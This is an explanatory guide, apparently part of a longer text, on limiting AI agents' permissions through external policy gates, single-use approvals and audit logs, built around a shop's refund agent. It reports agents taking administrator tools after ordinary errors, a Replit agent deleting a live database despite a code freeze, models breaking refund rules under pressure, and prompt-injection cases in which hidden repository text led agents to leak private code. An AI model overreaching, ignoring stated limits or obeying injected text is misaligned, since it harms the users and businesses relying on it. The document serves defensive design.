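Hiding a tool from the model helps only if the agent's credential doesn't work for that tool either. If the payment key still permits refunds of any size, an intruder who takes over the agent's software can ignore the tool list and use the key directly.

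Enforcing the limits on calls and arguments requires a policy gate, which is software outside the model that allows, refuses or holds each proposed action. The gate should take the customer's identity from the login session and never from the conversation, where the customer can write anything. The daily limit caps total losses, which the 200-euro rule did not do. If the limit is 3,000 euros, someone who has found a way to trick the agent can get at most fifteen 200-euro refunds a day. Honest customers who request refunds after the limit is reached have to wait for staff.

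Limiting the data returned to the agent protects against mistakes that the other settings don't prevent. The agent can't reveal a home address it never received, however cleverly a customer asks.

### Agents often choose more power than they need

A company might hope to give an agent many tools and rely on it to choose the one with the fewest privileges. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. They wrote 544 scenarios, each with a task and six simulated tools. Three tools had modest privileges, and three had more than the task required, such as administrator access or the ability to skip a safety check. Each tool could complete the task alone. Two AI models checked this for every scenario, and human reviewers then discarded doubtful cases.

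The first call to any modest tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call to the same tool succeeded. The powerful tools worked on the first call. Each model had five turns, and the researchers counted a scenario as over-privileged if the model used a powerful tool before trying every modest one. They also recorded how many modest tools it had tried by then, to separate models that used a powerful tool immediately from those that did so after a modest one failed.

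In one scenario, a user asked for a student to be enrolled in a biology course. A small model, Qwen3-4B, called the normal enrolment tool and received a message to retry. It then switched to an administrator's tool, which enrolled the student without the usual checks.

The table shows the share of scenarios in which each of the eleven main models overreached. The last two columns cover scenarios where the powerful tools offered administrator-level authority and scenarios where those tools affected more users or systems than necessary.

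| Model | All scenarios | Administrator-level authority | Wider reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 84% | 37% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 56% | 73% | 28% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43% | 52% | 24% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37% | 50% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33% | 42% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 32% | 37% | 22% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 22% | 27% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 27% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 14% | 2% |
| GLM-5 | 9% | 13% | 1% |
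| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 3% | 4% | 1% |

GPT-5.2 overreached mostly after setbacks. It did so in 53 scenarios, and it started with a powerful tool in only 5 of them. In 13 it had first tried one modest tool, and in 35 it had tried two. A test in which every tool worked the first time would have made it look almost perfectly restrained.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce overreach. In Ministral-8B, a small model, the training cut the score on a test of harmful behaviour from 67 to 11 per cent, but overreach fell only from 69 to 63 per cent. In Qwen2.5-7B, overreach rose from 50 to 61 per cent. This makes sense, because the scenarios contained no obviously harmful requests.

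Yang and colleagues then added instructions to prefer tools with minimal permissions and to retry at the same level before moving up. This reduced overreach, but less so once tools began to fail. Training worked better. The researchers first showed models 1,994 examples of restrained tool use, then trained them with rewards, adding 1 point when a model finished with low-permission tools alone and subtracting 1 when it used a powerful tool too soon. Qwen3-8B's overreach rate fell from 65 to 27 per cent, with little change in its scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests.

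The practice tasks were new, but they used the same pattern of one failure followed by success, so the improvement may not carry over fully to messier systems. The original instructions also told models that they could try other tools after a failure but didn't tell them to prefer less powerful ones, so the results show what agents do by default. Newer models may do better. Even so, removing the powerful tool is much better than relying on a trained model that overreaches in a quarter of cases.

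### Counting what a GitHub token reaches

An agent can do more than its number of tools suggests, because most tools work on many things. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code in collections called repositories. If the programmer signs the assistant in with an older type of token, which covers every repository the programmer can access, the assistant can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write. In their worked example, the token covers 50 repositories, 48 of them private.

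If an assistant has about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and every tool works in all 50 repositories, it can use about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository (40 × 50), and 800 of them (16 × 50) allow changes. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools there. A token made for that task would permit just those two combinations, neither of which allows changes.

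The count gives listing issues and overwriting code equal weight, so it only roughly measures danger, but it does show how much an attacker gains from a broad token. In one reported attack, an instruction placed in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A token restricted to reading the public repository would have prevented this.

### Where narrowing fails

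The programmer may next ask the assistant to fix a failing build, and nobody will know which files need changing until the assistant finds the fault. If the token's permissions are fixed at the start, they will be either too narrow for the assistant to finish the task or broad enough to cover every likely case.

Parkinson and colleagues propose letting the permissions stretch and shrink during the work. The agent starts with a small baseline and can borrow more, within limits its owner has set. Each loan has a time limit, for example 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. It also uses up a budget that slowly refills, at a cost per minute of

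s × (the sum of h × w over all borrowed permissions).

Here w is the power of a permission, 1 for reading and 3 for writing. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The factor s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination: text from strangers, private data, and a way to change or send things outside. It is 1.5 when the agent has one of the three and 3 when it has two. The system always refuses the third.

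Suppose the assistant has read public issues, which count as text from strangers, and now has to fix the build in a public repository. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds a second risk factor, so holding both permissions uses 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An assistant that holds both for 20 minutes from the start uses 240 units. One that reads for six minutes, adds write access for six more and then returns both permissions uses 93, including a small addition for the repeated request.

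In a simulated attack, hidden text told the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrowed access to eight private repositories before the price stopped it, and held each for 11 to 18 minutes until the budget ran out. The rule against the forbidden combination blocked publication. These figures are illustrative and depend on the chosen settings, and nobody yet knows whether real agents would economize when they see prices. Written instructions had only a weak effect in Yang and colleagues' study, which is a reason to doubt that they would, but a system-enforced budget would still limit an agent that ignored it.

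Strict rules also block legitimate work. The ban on combining strangers' text, private data and outside communication would stop an assistant that had read public issues from moving private code into a public repository, even if the owner asked it to. Parkinson and colleagues would let the owner approve a one-time exception. Similarly, if the broken lamp was a present, the refund agent can't open the order because the person complaining didn't place it. The shop needs a way to pass such cases to a member of staff.

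Without one, people tend to widen permissions until the complaints stop. Parkinson and colleagues cite research that found excess permissions in 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub. An agent that is refused access may also look for another way to get it. NIST warned in an August post that even a tightly restricted agent may exploit a vulnerability or use a forgotten credential to reach its goal.

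An AI agent can also keep its permissions after its task ends. In an October 2026 survey by Delinea, 42 per cent of IT and security leaders said their organizations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Only 36 per cent of IT respondents said they could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data back to the person who authorized it. These results are self-reported, and Delinea has a commercial interest in them because it sells access-control software. The figures are useful mainly as a reason for a company to check its own access tokens.

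A token's expiry doesn't erase what the agent has already read. An assistant that opened a private file at ten o'clock may still have the contents in working memory at noon, after the token has expired, and could paste them into a public page. Parkinson and colleagues therefore keep the restriction in force until the company discards the agent's working memory, and apply it to any other agents that the agent has called on for help.

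## Checking and approving each action outside the model

If the refund agent's 200-euro limit exists only in its system prompt, the agent can read it and still pay more. In July 2025, an AI agent on Replit, a platform for building software, erased a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, even though its user had repeatedly declared a code freeze. A UT Austin lecture on the case points out that the freeze was only a verbal instruction, and the agent's credentials still worked on the live database.

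### Models told to ask first

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a test closer to the refund agent. A retail agent's prompt required refunds to go to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's account. When a scripted customer pressed for a refund to a different account, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of the strongest models, broke the rule.

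*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports a larger test on newer models. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each judged 150 cases five times, under the same system prompt, which required explicit approval before any dangerous action. Together they permitted the dangerous operation in 349 of 447 readable decisions (78.1 per cent). They were also inconsistent, as the five answers to a case agreed only 48.7 to 71.3 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

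In calculating the 78.1 per cent, Jing counted a request for approval as permission, because an agent with nobody watching may end up approving its own request. But a model that asked was following its prompt, so with a real reviewer the rate would depend on how often that person said yes. Jing scored the gate described below in the same way, so the convention doesn't favour it.

Christodorescu and colleagues add that nobody can prove a model will always enforce a rule, though engineers can sometimes prove this for conventional software. Jing summarises a control in OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a community catalogue of testable requirements: application code or a policy engine, never the model, must enforce access decisions.

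### One refund, step by step

Suppose the broken lamp cost 260 euros, which is over the limit. In a design like Jing's, the shop splits the work among four roles and takes the payment key away from the agent.

1. The agent is the proposer. It sends a structured request with four fields: refund, order 8841, 260 euros, original card.
2. The policy gate looks up the order itself and ignores whatever the agent or the customer has written about it. The order belongs to the signed-in customer, who paid 260 euros and has had no refund. The amount is over 200 euros, so the gate holds the request until a member of staff approves it.
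3. The executor is a small program that holds the payment key. It checks that the approval matches the request, pays the refund and keeps the payment service's receipt.
4. The auditor later compares the gate's decisions with the payment service's own statement. A payment with no matching decision means that someone went around the gate.

The gate would have allowed the refund immediately if the lamp had cost 80 euros. If the agent had proposed the wrong card, the gate would have refused and could have given a reason. *LedgerAgent* (2026) works through an example in which a customer who paid by gift card wants $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard. The gate blocks the refund call and sends the agent a message identifying the gift card that the policy permits. The agent relays this to the customer, who accepts.

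Explaining why an action was refused helps an agent that has made a mistake, but it also helps one that keeps looking for a way around the refusal. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the automatic mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, stops and turns to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

The gate gives the same answer every time because its rules are ordinary code. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write theirs in Datalog, a language for querying databases. The shop's rule for large refunds would look roughly like this:

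refuse(a) if refund(a) and amount(a) > 200 and not approved(a)

A refusal overrides any rule that would allow the action, and the company chooses what happens when no rule applies. Rules can also depend on what led to an action. For example, the gate can refuse to send an email outside the company if both a stranger's text and a confidential file influenced the email. This is similar to the combination that Parkinson and colleagues forbid.

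The guarantee holds only if every action goes through the gate, the gate receives accurate facts, and its rules match what the company wants. It is easy to leave something out of the rules. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into gate rules. A model that checked the results against the full policy found 14 changes that had passed the gate but broke policy clauses missing from the gate's rules. In one, the agent hadn't recalculated a price.

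*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) reports a simulation in which a refund agent handling 200 requests proposed 847 actions. The gate allowed 423, refused 312 and sent 112 to a person. When the researchers replayed the same actions with the refund limit raised from $500 to $1,000, 89 of the refused actions would have been allowed. A shop could test a looser rule this way before paying out any money.

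### What Jing's gate stopped

Jing tested the four-role design on an agent that runs commands on a Windows computer. These commands are much harder to check than a refund with four fields, because there are many ways to write a command that deletes a file.

The 313 test cases are 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attacks that disguise a dangerous operation, 31 that tamper with or misuse an approval, and 32 that break part of the system to see whether it refuses to act. Jing ran eight variants, from no protection to the full system, and the main results cover six. The attack rates cover only the 117 disguised attacks that could run.

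| Variant | Attacks permitted | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Gate that accepts only structured requests (18 attacks) | 22.2% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with a check of file contents before running | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

An operating-system sandbox restricts a program to certain files and resources, whatever commands it issues. With the four roles but no sandbox, the system permitted 36 attacks, almost a third of those tested. Adding a sandbox reduced that number to 9. The full system still had a false-allow rate of 23.0 per cent, a separate measure of the dangerous operations it permitted.

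The 7.7 per cent comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing then ran 94 of the attacks against the real one. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, 5 took effect, which is a nearly identical rate of 7.6 per cent. However, none of the five attacks that the simulation predicted would succeed was among the five that did. The overall rate is therefore better supported than any prediction about a particular kind of attack. The real sandbox clearly matters, because 45 of 88 attacks went from refused to executed when Jing switched it off.

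One person designed the system, wrote the tests and ran them, using one implementation on one computer. The tests begin once an agent has proposed an action, so they don't measure how often real agents propose dangerous ones. Jing also left out agents that collude. The results are good evidence that checks outside the model can stop many actions that a prompt doesn't stop, but the rates could be very different in another company's system.

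### The cost of wrongful refusals

The full system refused 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1 per cent. At that rate, it would refuse about 111 of every 1,000 legitimate actions. If a member of staff needs two minutes to clear each refusal, that would take 3.7 hours. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5.2 to 22.2 per cent, which would mean between 1.7 and 7.4 hours.

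Much of this burden looks avoidable. The gate refused none of the 54 tasks. All six refusals happened because the gate allowed work in folders where the sandbox didn't allow writing. A company should therefore make the two sets of permissions match before loosening either.

Unexplained refusals are also worth investigating. One bug made Jing's gate reject every request of certain kinds, but in the overall figures the gate just looked strict.

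With only the prompt to restrain it, Claude Opus 5 failed to carry out 1 of 30 ordinary tasks but permitted 53 of 59 disguised attacks. The comparison with the gate is rough because the samples differ. Spending a few hours of staff time on the gate's extra refusals may cost more than the occasional bad refund from a refund agent, but the refusals are easily worth it when an agent can delete a customer database.

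### Approvals for one action, used once

An approval should cover only the exact request the approver saw. If a member of staff approves a 260-euro refund and the agent can then change the amount to 2,600, the approval is no safeguard. The gate should therefore compute a fingerprint of the approved request, as a signing program does with model weights, and the executor should block the payment if the request no longer matches it.

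The same applies to a program that an agent wants to run. Jing's first version compared only the description of the action, and in a live test, two of seven altered files ran and deleted a decoy. Once the system also compared the files' contents, none of the seven ran. Across the benchmark, this check raised the share of altered actions blocked from 61.3 to 90.3 per cent.

The approval must also work only once, or the agent could use it to pay the same refund again. Jing's early system blocked 77.8 per cent of attempts to reuse an approval, and making approvals single-use raised this to 100 per cent. The executor marks each approval as used, so a failure elsewhere can't make it valid again. If the connection drops during a payment, the shop therefore can't just resend the request and has to check with the payment service whether the money moved.

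Two proposed internet standards would make such approvals portable between companies. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) ties the approver's signature to one exact action. *OASNT* (Thallapelly, 2026) also ties the signature to the description the approver saw on screen, so that nobody can show the approver one action and carry out another. Both are drafts of a kind that anyone may submit, and neither has been adopted as a standard.

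### When to ask a person, and what to show

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests an order for the checks. The gate first refuses anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. Which list an action belongs on depends on whether anyone can undo it and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. Actions that reach outside the company should usually go to a person, because nobody can recall a sent email or be sure of recovering a payment.

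The payment company Stripe already applies this to refunds. Under the default rules in its *Set up two-party approvals*, a person must approve any refund requested with a key marked as belonging to an agent. The shop can change the rule to cover only refunds above 200 euros, or to apply when an agent makes too many requests in a given time. Nobody can approve their own request, and requests expire after 14 days.

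The reviewer needs to see what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a routine request to run a setup script may not show what the script does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that prompts also show whether the user can undo the action.

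For the lamp refund, the screen should show the amount, the card, the customer's earlier refunds, the photo and the rule that made the gate hold the request. These facts should come from the shop's records. Stripe also lets the agent attach a justification, which the reviewer should treat as a claim by the party asking for money. Some tools also let the reviewer edit a request, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The reviewer could then reduce a refund to the price of the broken part, but the edited request needs a new fingerprint.

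### How approval becomes a habit

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check by a model blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

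Anthropic was studying its own product and used the results to justify replacing the prompts with the automated check. The testers also didn't have their own projects at risk, so engineers guarding a live system may well do better. But low stakes don't explain why testers did worse later in a session. Even with its automated check, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

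*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real work. The study followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4 per cent in their latest tenth, while comments per review fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. However, the agents' code may have improved, and the study had no direct measure of its quality, so the data can't separate earned trust from habit.

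Fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3 per cent of these unrequested actions.

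Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average, but approved 66.8 per cent of the extras they were asked about. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, leaving most decisions for later. Some approvals may have been sensible, since a person might want travel insurance. The simulation involved no real money, and Yan added some participants to the rules group after random assignment ended. Still, the result suggests that people may not use a policy screen to set firm limits.

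Asking people to approve whole plans may work better than asking them to approve single steps. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, though many of those rejections may reflect taste more than safety. The gate then has to hold the agent to the approved plan. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by one person.

### Agents that approve each other

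If human approvers tire, a company may want a second agent to do the approving. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial of this in a small office shop run by an AI agent. Anthropic added a manager agent, partly to stop the shopkeeper agent from giving too much away. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them, and the number of refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they had many of the same blind spots.

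A second check helps much less when it misses the same bad actions as the first. If two checks each miss 17 per cent of bad actions and their mistakes are unrelated, about 3 per cent get past both (0.17 × 0.17), but if they make the same mistakes, 17 per cent do.

Claude Code's automated check missed 17 per cent of 52 actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary ones. Anthropic shows the checking model the user's messages and the proposed actions, but hides the agent's explanations so that they can't sway it towards approval. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but treated a vague instruction from the user as consent.

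When one agent passes a task to another, the receiving agent may treat it as the user's own request, even if the user never asked for it. Anthropic therefore checks the task at the handover and again when the result comes back. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) track a request's whole path between agents and apply fixed rules that allow it, block it or ask the user. No attack succeeded in their benchmark tests, including confused-deputy attacks from one agent to another. However, Yang and colleagues' experiments show that agents can exceed their authority without an attacker, by choosing overly powerful tools after an ordinary error. Ji, Wu and colleagues assumed that agents do so only when an attacker prompts them.

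An independent approver would need its own credentials and its own access to the order records, and the proposing agent must not be able to give it instructions. Using a different model from the proposer's would make shared mistakes less likely, though models from different companies may still make some of the same mistakes. The gate should also reject approvals from any agent that the proposer started or directs.

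A human approver isn't necessarily independent either. Stripe treats an agent's key as separate from the account's administrator, so the owner of a one-person shop can approve refunds that their own agent proposes. In a larger company, an employee who can edit the agent's prompt and approve its refunds could tell the agent to propose a refund and then approve it.

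## What the log must record

The log must record who changed the refund agent's prompt and who approved its refunds. Otherwise, it can't show that the same employee did both.

A company can work out what to record by listing the questions an investigator would ask and giving each one a field.

### One refund, field by field

Suppose a staff member has approved the 260-euro refund for the broken lamp, and the executor has paid it. A complete record of the payment could look like this.

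| Question | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| When did it happen? | Time | 3 December 2026, 10:42:07 UTC |
| Which agent acted, and on which model? | Agent, model and prompt versions | Refund agent 2.3; model release of 3 November; system prompt 14 |
| For whom? | Person served | Customer 3107 |
| Under what authority? | Delegation and permission | From the head of customer support to the refund agent; one refund on order 8841; expires 10:50 |
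| After reading what? | Inputs | The customer's message, one photo and order 8841, each with an ID and a fingerprint |
| Doing what, to which resource? | Operation and target | Refund of 260 euros on order 8841, to the original card |
| Which rule or person allowed it? | Rule and approver | Refund rule 7, version 3; staff member S-12, at 10:41 |
| With what result? | Outcome | Paid; payment service receipt R-90417 |
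| Who wrote this record? | Recorder | The executor |
| What else belongs to the same job? | Linking identifiers | Support conversation 5520; previous record: the approval |

Taking the fields away one at a time shows why the shop needs each of them.

| Missing field | What the shop can no longer establish |
|---|---|
| Time | Whether the payment came before or after the approval |
| Versions | Whether a wrong refund came from yesterday's prompt or this morning's |
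| Person served | Whether the person asking for the money was the one who placed the order |
| Authority | Whether the agent was entitled to pay, or used a permission it should have lost |
| Inputs | Whether the agent had read a hidden instruction before it proposed the refund |
| Operation and target | How much money left, and for which order |
| Rule and approver | Whether somebody approved the refund or the gate let it through by mistake |
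| Outcome | Whether the customer got the money |
| Recorder | Whether the entry rests only on the agent's own account |
| Linking identifiers | Which of the morning's complaints led to this payment |

Ready-made lists of log fields can leave out ones that an investigator needs. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing company, suggests seven: time, trace ID, agent ID, session ID, type of operation, reason for the decision, and outcome. It has no field for the person served or for the agent's authority. A shop that logged only these fields would know that its agent made a refund and the reason the agent gave, but not who asked for the money or who allowed the refund.

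### Full fields that name nobody

A field can also be filled in without providing the information it is meant to record. If nine people on the support desk approve refunds through one shared login, the approver field always reads "support-desk". An automatic check for empty fields will pass, but the log won't show who approved each refund. The gate can't enforce segregation of duties either, because the person approving a refund through the shared login could be the one who edited the prompt an hour earlier. The order database's own log is a useful cross-check because the agent can't edit it, but a shared key for the agent makes that check weaker.

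*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a way to link the records of several agents. It uses separate fields for who acted and who they acted for. When an agent adds an event to a calendar in the paper's sample record, the record lists the agent as the actor and the user as the person it acted for. This works only if the agent and the user have separate accounts.

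### Refusals, failures and timing

The log should record both refused and completed actions. If a customer tries forty strangers' order numbers and is refused each time, a log of completed actions contains no trace of the attempt, and those refusals may be the only warning the shop gets. AWS warns against recording only errors, because nobody can reconstruct a sequence of events without the steps that succeeded.

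*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format for agents, gives every record one of five outcomes: success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated. The difference between a timeout and a failure matters for payments because after a timeout the money may already have moved.

Sharif also lists nine codes for why the system refused an action, such as a missing permission, a revoked agent or a repeated request. Codes like these make faults easier to find. A long run of refusals with the same code might have exposed the bug in Jing's gate sooner.

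The first version of the format, from March 2026, didn't specify when to write a record. A company could write all its records afterwards and still comply, although such a log can't prove that any check took place before the money moved. The August version adds a field showing whether the record was written before, during or after the action. A decision to refuse an action or pass it to a person needs a record beforehand, as does any payment by a system that EU law classes as high-risk. Once such a payment is complete, it gets a second record, which should include the ID of the first.

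Both records can contain the word "success", but in the first it means only that the payment was allowed. Sharif's worked example, a £500 transfer, has six records, from the start of the session to its close. All six have the outcome "success", but only one records a payment, so anyone counting payments has to check each record's type and timing as well as its outcome.

Kühlewind and Birkholz also want the log to record actions that should have gone to a person but didn't. Somebody usually has to add these entries later, because a gate that had detected the problem would have held the action.

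### Changes to the agent and its controls

The log must record changes to the system as well as the actions it takes. If an agent pays 40 refunds on Monday and 300 on Tuesday, somebody may have edited its prompt, or the supplier may have replaced the model. Records of the refunds alone would not show either change.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the fullest treatment. It describes a fictional bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank needs to know which version of the model was answering customers that day, what prompt and settings it had, and who had approved them. Many companies would have to piece this together from configuration files, test records and emails. The paper's proposed framework covers a model's whole life cycle.

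| Stage | What to record |
|---|---|
| Building the original model | Sources and licences of the data, filtering, dataset versions, training settings, tests behind the release |
| Choosing a model | Exact version, supplier, licence, intended and excluded uses, responsible owner |
| Adapting and testing it | Versions of the training data, prompts, tools and safety rules; test results; the decision to release |
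| Putting it into service | What went live, where, for which users and with which settings; who may change it or undo the change |
| Running it | Usage, regular checks, complaints, incidents, repairs and updates |

The online shop buys its model from a supplier, so its own trail starts when it chooses one. After that, it needs a record of every change to data, weights, prompts, tools, permissions and logging settings. Each record should identify the old and new versions, who made the change and who approved it. The shop also has to keep the old versions themselves, because an entry reading "prompt 13 replaced by prompt 14" is of little use if nobody can see that the refund limit went from 200 euros to 2,000.

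Ojewale and colleagues put human decisions in the same log as technical changes. An approval might authorize a dataset or a release. A waiver allows an exception to the normal rules for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a statement by a responsible person, for example that the tests are complete. Each entry records who decided and why, what the decision covers, and any conditions.

Waivers are easy to forget because they often begin as a quick favour. Suppose that, from 20 December to 2 January, the head of customer support lets the agent refund up to 300 euros without approval. If nobody logs the waiver, a 280-euro refund on 27 December looks like a fault in the gate. If the waiver is set without an end date, the gate may still be allowing such refunds in March.

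Permissions need the same treatment, especially for agents that borrow access for a few minutes at a time, as Parkinson and colleagues propose. Kühlewind and Birkholz log each change to an agent's permissions, with the old permissions, the new ones, the cause and the person responsible. An investigator can work out from these records what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

The log should record changes to the logging settings, because they can hide everything that follows. Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents, logs changes to an agent's sign-in settings, plugins and logging configuration, according to Microsoft. Administrators can still switch off audit logs for the whole organization, so the record of their doing so should be stored somewhere they don't control.

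Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source library to show that such a trail is practical. The library adds these records to common training and serving software, and a compliance officer can enter an approval or a waiver without changing the application's code. They leave it to later research to find out how auditors would use such a trail and whether it changes anyone's behaviour.

### One identifier for the whole job

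The lamp refund leaves records in the chat system, the order database, the gate and the payment service. The shop could match them by time on a quiet day, but not when the agent is handling sixty conversations at once and the systems' clocks differ by a second.

Kühlewind and Birkholz instead give every record from one job the same trace ID. Each record also has a parent ID, which identifies the record that led to it. They divide records into four types: interactions with people, actions, delegations and changes in permission. The lamp's trail, with conversation number 5520 as its trace ID, might run as follows.

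1. Interaction I-1: the customer reports the broken lamp and attaches a photo.
2. Action A-1, parent I-1: the refund agent reads order 8841.
3. Delegation D-1, parent A-1: the refund agent gives the photo agent two minutes' access to the product description.
4. Action A-2, parent D-1: the photo agent reads the description.
5. Permission change P-1, parent A-2: staff member S-12 approves a refund of 260 euros.
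6. Action A-3, parent P-1: the executor pays.

An investigator who starts with the payment and follows the parent IDs backwards reaches the approval, the photo check, the order and finally the complaint. The trace ID travels with each request, either in the access token or in the message's header, and each system copies it into its own records, so no central program has to match the records up afterwards. If one system drops the ID, the chain breaks there. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them is best placed to prevent this.

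The same method works between companies. The payment service can log the refund under the shop's trace ID, recording the request it received rather than the one the agent reports having sent. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's example, a traveller asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Linked records would show where the request for a cheap fare got lost, and so whom to ask for a refund.

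Companies may not want to share whole logs, particularly when they contain training data or trade secrets. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a supplier publish a signed pointer to a log entry, with a few harmless details such as the model's version and fingerprint. The customer's auditor can then confirm that the entry exists and matches the model in use, without seeing the rest of the log.

A shared identifier also reduces privacy. The payment service could use the trace ID and the list of agents to learn who had worked on the complaint and roughly how many steps it took. Two services that see the same ID can combine what they know about a customer. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the list at the shop's boundary with a meaningless code that only the shop can look up. Outside investigators then need the shop's help to follow the trail. Kühlewind and Birkholz also acknowledge that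 their design can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with operators who all collude.

### Two drafts with different gaps

This architecture and the Agent Audit Trail cover different questions, but both are individual drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF has adopted neither, so neither is a standard, and both expire in early 2027 unless renewed.

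| Question | Sample action record from Kühlewind and Birkholz | Record format from Sharif |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent and model? | Agent, but no model version | Agent and its software version; model optional |
| For whom? | The user | No field |
| Under what authority? | Permission, expiry time and chain of delegation | How well the agent's identity has been verified, but not what it may do |
| After reading what? | Only through the parent record | Optional fingerprint of the input |
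| Doing what? | Service and operation | Tool name and a fingerprint of the details |
| Allowed by which rule or person? | In a separate record | Optional |
| With what result? | Not in the sample | Required |
| Linked to other agents? | One trace ID for the whole job | A separate trail for each agent, matched at the hand-off |

Kühlewind and Birkholz cover people and authority better, and Sharif covers results better. The gaps in the calendar example may only reflect an early draft, since Kühlewind and Birkholz describe the field names as placeholders. The Agent Audit Trail's lack of a field for the person served is more serious, because it is meant to be a finished format. A shop that adopted it for refunds would have to add its own field for the customer.

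The drafts agree that a separate component should write the records where possible, because an agent that logs its own actions can leave some out. AGTP-LOG, a draft on the IETF (2026) site, does not let the audited party write any of the trail. Because the formats are still changing, a company is better off recording all the facts now, under any field names, and converting them later.

### How much of the content to keep

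A log can record that the customer sent a message without recording what it said. There are three common depths.

| Depth | Stored for the customer's message | What an investigator can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | Sender, time and message ID | See that the agent received a message | No way to check a copy of it |
| Metadata and fingerprints | The same, plus a fingerprint of the text | Check whether a surviving copy is genuine | Useless if no copy survives |
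| Full content | The whole text | Read what the agent read | Exposes private data to anyone who can open the log |

The audit records for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, contain only metadata. Microsoft lists fields for the user, the time, the application, the versions of the agent and the model, and the files, emails and other resources that Copilot opened. For each resource, the record can show whether Copilot read, created or changed it, whether a policy blocked access, and whether the system detected a prompt injection in it. The user's question and Copilot's answer appear only as ID numbers, and a flag marks attempts to get around the model's restrictions. A flaw reported in 2025 left some file accesses out of the records.

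The text is stored outside the log, in the user's mailbox, where investigators can search for it, as Microsoft's *Investigate and delete Copilot activity with eDiscovery* explains. Copilot Studio likewise logs only the ID of a conversation's transcript. Because of this separation, a colleague who only needs to count file accesses doesn't see an employee's question about an illness. Metadata can still reveal sensitive information, since the records include file names, and a name like "Redundancies-March.docx" could reveal planned layoffs.

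Microsoft also lets an organization set the retention period for the text to zero days. The audit record then refers to a conversation that no longer exists. If an employee produces a copy, none of the fields Microsoft lists can prove the copy is genuine.

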